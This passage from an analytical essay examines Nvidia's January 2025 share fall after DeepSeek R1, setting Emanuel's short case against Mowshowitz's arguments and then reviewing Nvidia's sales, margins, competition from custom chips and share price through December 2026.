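The pattern of losses is much better evidence. A commenter on Mowshowitz's first post asked why American electricity shares had fallen by 20–28% if tariffs were the cause, and why TSMC, the company tariffs would most obviously hurt, had lost less than many other AI shares. By Lee's own figures, TSMC fell 12% and AMD only 6%, although TSMC makes AMD's advanced chips too. TSMC also makes the processors in Apple's phones, and Apple's shares rose.

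Investors reacted differently to actual tariffs. When Trump announced sweeping import tariffs in April 2025, Nvidia fell 8%, Apple 9% and the computer maker Dell 19%, according to Fortune (2025). The comparison is imperfect because those tariffs covered many kinds of goods and left out chips for the time being. Even so, it is hard to see how the threat of tariffs could make Nvidia fall twice as far and Apple not at all. Someone may have traded on a tip that Monday, but tariffs can't explain most of the fall.

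### Reasons for a rational fall

Mowshowitz also quoted people who thought investors might have had good reasons to sell. The pseudonymous commentator Roon suggested that DeepSeek's success might lead Washington to restrict Nvidia's foreign sales more tightly, and that a first-rate open model might scare off the investors who fund American labs, leaving fewer buyers for chips. The only explanation Roon rejected outright was that the world would want less compute.

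Tighter export rules would hurt Nvidia, and Liu thought they might extend to countries near China, such as Thailand and Singapore. But like tariffs, they don't explain why shares in the power company Vistra fell too. Chips that Nvidia can't sell abroad are available to American data centres, whose demand for electricity should help Vistra.

Weaker funding for the labs fits the pattern better, because a lab that can't raise money doesn't build data centres or buy chips or power. It also fits Apple's gains, since Apple was not trying to build the most advanced models. But the effect may be too small to explain the fall, because Nvidia's biggest customers were very rich technology companies that could pay for chips out of their own profits.

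Liu offered a more technical reason, from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. GPUs are good at doing many calculations at once. If the kind of training behind R1 turned out to work best as a long series of small steps done one after another, labs would want different hardware, and Nvidia would have to share its profits with whoever made it. This was a real possibility, but Liu didn't think it had driven the sell-off.

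Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, expected cheaper models to increase the use of compute in the long run. He said Nvidia's shares were falling anyway because investors were still adjusting to the shock of R1. Mowshowitz objected that a share price is supposed to reflect the long run already. If investors could tell that a share would fall today and recover next week, they would buy it today and it wouldn't fall.

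The arithmetic supports Mowshowitz. At 30 times earnings, the multiple Emanuel had objected to, a year of Nvidia's profit is about 3% of the share price, so a temporary setback would have to wipe out five years of profit at that level to justify a 17% fall. Thompson's answer works better as a point about uncertainty. Investors who become less certain about a company's future may reasonably pay less for its shares until they know more, even if they still expect it to do well.

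### What the rebound can show

On Tuesday Nvidia's shares rose 8.8%, recovering 43% of their loss, since a share that falls from 100 to 83 and then gains 8.8% stands at 90.3. Mowshowitz wrote that they had recovered half, which is slightly too high. The shares were down 11% when he was writing on Monday. Anyone who bought then was down almost 7% by the close and up about 1.5% a day later.

The rebound was also narrow. Fortune reported that by Tuesday afternoon the main index of chip shares had gained only slightly, and so had Broadcom, which had fallen about as far as Nvidia. If investors had simply changed their minds about how much compute the world needs, the other chipmakers should have recovered too.

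The efficient-market hypothesis allows prices to swing widely as long as nobody can reliably predict the swings, so a fall of 17% followed by a rise of 8.8% does not prove that the market was inefficient. Mowshowitz and his friends thought the shares were too cheap on Monday, and the shares rose on Tuesday, but one success could easily be luck. To refute the hypothesis, they would need a rule that kept making money after allowing for risk, such as buying chip shares after every scare about more efficient AI. The rebound also does not show that Monday's price was wrong, because new information may have reached investors overnight and nobody knew what Nvidia was worth.

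The delay is stronger evidence against market efficiency because it doesn't depend on knowing Nvidia's true value. If DeepSeek's low costs justified a lower share price, the price should have fallen when DeepSeek published them, and otherwise investors had no reason to sell over them a month later.

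## Other critics of the short case, and Nvidia's results to December 2026

Few of the people who argued about Nvidia in early 2025 discussed Emanuel's essay. Like Mowshowitz, most argued about whether cheaper AI was bad for the company, though several reached parts of Emanuel's case on their own.

### Other arguments from early 2025

Liu said that analysts who assumed a fixed amount of AI work were committing the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that machines leave less work for people. Liu mocked them with a satire, written with R1's help, in which investors ruin Edison because they think his efficient light bulbs will kill the demand for electricity. Liu was criticizing analysts in the press, but the criticism also applies to Emanuel's division of demand by 25 or 30. However, the satire uses only cases in which demand grew, and omits cases such as LED bulbs, which usually reduce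 a household's spending on lighting.

Liu also reproduced a note attributed to Morgan Stanley but could not confirm that it was genuine. The note cited Nvidia's claim that algorithms had become more than 1,000 times as efficient over the previous decade. Nvidia's sales had grown enormously over that time, so a further tenfold gain would not necessarily hurt the company.

Liu still thought, much as Emanuel did, that AI would keep growing but Nvidia's margins might not last. Google could start selling its TPUs (tensor processing units, its custom AI chips), and Amazon, Microsoft and various start-ups had their own designs. Liu expected TSMC to gain most, because chip designers would compete for its factories.

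The economist Olivier Blanchard called DeepSeek's advance probably the largest positive shock in history to total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour, equipment and other inputs. After some people brought up electricity, he restated the claim, with a smiley, as the largest one-day change in the present value of future productivity growth. A commenter, James Steuart, thought electric light had done far more than a small gain in computing efficiency. Mowshowitz replied that the bigger inventions of the past had improved much smaller economies. He added that investors had reacted to this gain by selling the companies that supplied its inputs.

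The remark is funny, but a gain for the users of an input also helps its sellers only if the Jevons effect holds.

Pessimism about inference also gave investors a coherent reason to sell. Suppose that most spending on compute goes on inference, and that giving a model more compute soon stops improving its answers. Then a model can either do a task with a fixed amount of compute or not do it at all. If that amount falls tenfold, total demand for compute falls unless people find ten times as many tasks for the model. This view was plausible in January 2025, when reasoning models could make good use of only as much reasoning as their training had prepared them for, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, needed constant supervision. Emanuel's case was different, because he accepted that more reasoning gives better answers.

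The reply is that this argument works only if AI stops improving for two or three years. If better models use more compute per token, or if users start paying for longer reasoning, the compute per request rises again. Events supported this reply. When Nvidia (2026) published its annual results in February 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, credited AI agents with the growth in demand.

In *p.b.'s Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, p.b. (2024) gave three risks to Nvidia in a separate bear case that does not mention Emanuel. The first is that China might invade or blockade Taiwan. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion within five years at about 25%. The second is that all the large customers might switch to their own chips. The third is that Nvidia might lose its technical advantages, for instance if cheaper hardware could run CUDA code or Cerebras came to dominate inference.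 Another user replied that this would not require anyone to copy CUDA, since Nvidia could keep its lead in training while inference became a cheap commodity and most of the market.

The Taiwan scenario is not among Emanuel's five threats, and it has not happened. It would also stop TSMC from making many of the chips designed by Nvidia's rivals, so it is a reason to avoid the whole industry. According to p.b., all three dangers would become more likely if AI advanced quickly and created a lot of value. Mowshowitz held Nvidia because he thought investors underrated advanced AI. But the more valuable AI becomes, the more Nvidia's customers gain by replacing an expensive supplier, and an AI that can design chips would make Nvidia's skills less scarce.

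Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, predicted the fall the day before it happened. On the Monday morning, in *Nvidia could soon take a serious hit, too*, he pointed out that the shares were already down more than 10% before the market opened. The short post gives no reason to think that the lower price was right.

### Sales and margins

Emanuel asked what would happen to Nvidia's shares if sales grew by 85% and the gross margin fell to 70%. Nvidia's fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, covers almost exactly the year after his essay.

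| | Emanuel's disappointing case | Fiscal 2026 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth over a year | 85% | 65% | 103% |
| Gross margin | 70% | 71.1% | 74.8% |

Nvidia's sales rose from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Gross profit was $153.5 billion, 9% less than in Emanuel's disappointing scenario, but the shares ended the year higher than they were before his essay.

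Investors had probably been expecting less than he implied. At $143 a share, with about 24.5 billion shares, Nvidia was worth $3.5 trillion on the Friday before the fall. If that was 20 times estimated sales, as the essay said, the estimate was about $175 billion. Nvidia's 65% growth would have disappointed investors who expected sales to double, but it put sales 23% above that estimate.

Nvidia's margin fell, as Emanuel had feared, but because of export restrictions. It was about 61% in the quarter to April 2025, calculated by subtracting the later quarters from the annual figures. Washington had just restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The margin was back at 75.0% by the last quarter of the year, so these figures show little sign that competitors were forcing prices down.

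Growth then sped up. Nvidia sold $81.6 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and $96.2 billion in the second, with a 75.0% margin in both. On 17 November 2026 it reported third-quarter sales of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), the company expects sales to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028.

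The forecast for the current quarter is more favourable to Emanuel. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives expected sales of about $130 billion, with no data-centre chips sold to China, and a gross margin of 71–72%, close to his 70%. One weak quarter may only reflect the cost of introducing new products, such as the Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia has begun to ship, so it will take several more quarters to show whether competition is involved.

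All these figures come from Nvidia, and the Securities and Exchange Commission is looking into its accounting. On 4 December 2026 the company missed the deadline for its detailed quarterly report. It admitted to "material weaknesses" in its financial controls and told investors to stop relying on its earlier assurances about those controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no misstatements in its published accounts.

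### Cheaper AI and higher spending

Emanuel's warning that total demand for compute might fall by a factor of 25 or 30 did not come true. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by 68% in fiscal 2026 while the company was making AI cheaper, so its customers evidently did not respond to cheaper computing by buying less of it. Nvidia cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which its Blackwell Ultra chips ran AI agents at a thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous generation, which included the H100, though Nvidia chose the comparison.

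*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In Sequoia's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put the fall at about 60-fold a year for models of equal quality.

Meanwhile, capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October, their plans for 2026 totalled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

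The Jevons effect predicts this. If the four companies' investment is a fair guide to spending on compute, and lower costs caused the whole 80% rise, then 13^(*e* − 1) = 1.8 and the price elasticity *e* is about 1.23. Mowshowitz's argument requires an elasticity above one.

But spending might have risen anyway. If it would have doubled in 2026 without any fall in costs, a rise of only 80% means that cheaper AI slightly reduced spending, and the same calculation gives an elasticity of about 0.96. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the fall in costs, so these figures can't show which elasticity is right.

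The main difficulty is that models became far more capable over the same period. Many customers in 2026 were paying for agents to do work that no model could have done in January 2025, and they might have paid for it even if costs had stayed the same. Mowshowitz could fairly reply that efficiency helped to produce the better models, since he had expected labs to put their savings into training. That makes his forecast look good, but it is a broader claim than the Jevons effect. The investment figures also reflect what companies expect people to buy, and those expectations may be wrong.

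### Custom chips, CUDA and the start-ups

Emanuel was right that leading labs could manage largely without Nvidia. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (April 2026) discusses an interview in which Huang had to explain why Google and Anthropic had trained their main models, Gemini and Claude, on Google's TPUs. Anthropic trained and ran its models mostly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, while OpenAI still relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia.

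Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic early on, which drew it towards their chips, and Huang blamed himself for not doing the same. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic at least proved that switching was possible, though perhaps only for a lab with long-term investment, large scale and staff who already knew TPUs.

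It is hard to tell how much AI work runs on custom chips, partly because Google uses many of its own, but Nvidia's sales are indirect evidence. Its largest cloud customers, most of which design chips themselves, bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the latest quarter. Sales to other data-centre customers rose 195% in a year, to $47.5 billion. Working back from the totals, sales to the largest group rose by about 71%, which is slower than the rest, as one would expect from Emanuel's argument, but still fast. Huang has been financing new cloud companies, which helps to explain why the other group grew so much.

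Custom chips may save less than Emanuel calculated when he compared a $40,000 Nvidia chip with a custom one that was half as fast and cost its owner $4,000. Many companies need a partner to help design and supply a custom chip, and Huang said that partners such as Broadcom earn margins of about 65%. At that margin, a chip that costs $4,000 to make sells for about $11,400, and its advantage over Nvidia's chip in performance per dollar falls from 5 times to 1.75 times. If Nvidia earned its average margin of 75% on its chip instead of 90%, it would charge $16,000, and the custom chip would have to be at least 71% as fast as Nvidia's to be worth buying. Huang has a motive to play down his rivals, but a partner's margin is a cost that Emanuel's example leaves out.

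Mowshowitz thought Nvidia was protected from Google mainly because Google chose not to publish the software it uses on its TPUs. Publishing it would make TPUs much more attractive, but Google preferred to keep the advantage for its own AI. He accepted that Nvidia had real strengths but thought Huang was exaggerating them. He wrote that Huang's answer about what would stop rivals from designing equally good chips "doesn't show us much of a moat yet". He was still happy to own Nvidia shares.

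He put more weight on Nvidia's huge advance orders for scarce components, which he called a big medium-term advantage but not a lasting one against serious competition. Those commitments have since reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. They weaken Emanuel's point that any rich company can have TSMC make its chips, because a newcomer also needs parts that Nvidia may already have reserved.

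CUDA mattered less to Nvidia's biggest customers than its reputation suggested. Anthropic runs the same models on three kinds of chip, and Mowshowitz judged the loss of efficiency from switching to be moderate in most cases. Like Emanuel, he expected AI to make switching easier. Patel, however, argued that Nvidia's advantage was never really about CUDA, because labs design their models around particular chips. DeepSeek designed its mixture-of-experts models to suit Nvidia's chips, and they run poorly on TPUs, a problem that translating the code does not solve.

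In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's inference technology on a non-exclusive basis. Its cash-flow statement lists $13 billion under Groq's name, nearly twice what it had paid for Mellanox. Emanuel had evidently identified a valuable technology, but he had also noted that Nvidia could outspend its rivals on research, and the same profits allowed it to buy a rival's work. Cerebras stayed independent and won a major customer in OpenAI, which announced in January 2026 that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing by 2028. For comparison, Nvidia is working with a single cloud company, CoreWeave, on more than 5,000 megawatts by 2030.

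### The share price

Nvidia's shares rose from about $143 just before the DeepSeek fall to a record of roughly $240 on 6 October 2026. By 19 November they were nearly 40% below that record, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). They partly recovered, then dropped 7.8% on 4 December to almost 45% below the record, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). That implies a price of about $134.

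Other chip stocks fell too. Their main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would pay off.

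Huang resigned in November while the board investigated his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company, and returned after 11 days. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, reported that the 14% fall in Nvidia's shares on 20 November came amid news that the SEC was examining its accounts. Doubts about the return on AI spending partly overlap with Emanuel's case, but the scandal is unrelated to it.

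The result still looks like the one Emanuel described, in which a company does very well but its shares do not. Nvidia's earnings per share more than tripled, from $2.94 in the year to January 2025 to $9.31 in the four quarters to October 2026. The share price still fell 6%, because it went from about 49 times the past year's earnings to about 14 times.

Mowshowitz's purchase has done slightly better. The shares were at about $127 when he was writing on the Monday of the fall, so anyone who bought then was up almost 90% in October 2026 and about 5% by 4 December. An investor who sold Nvidia short at $143 just before the fall would have been $97 a share behind in October and about $9 ahead by 4 December, before borrowing costs.
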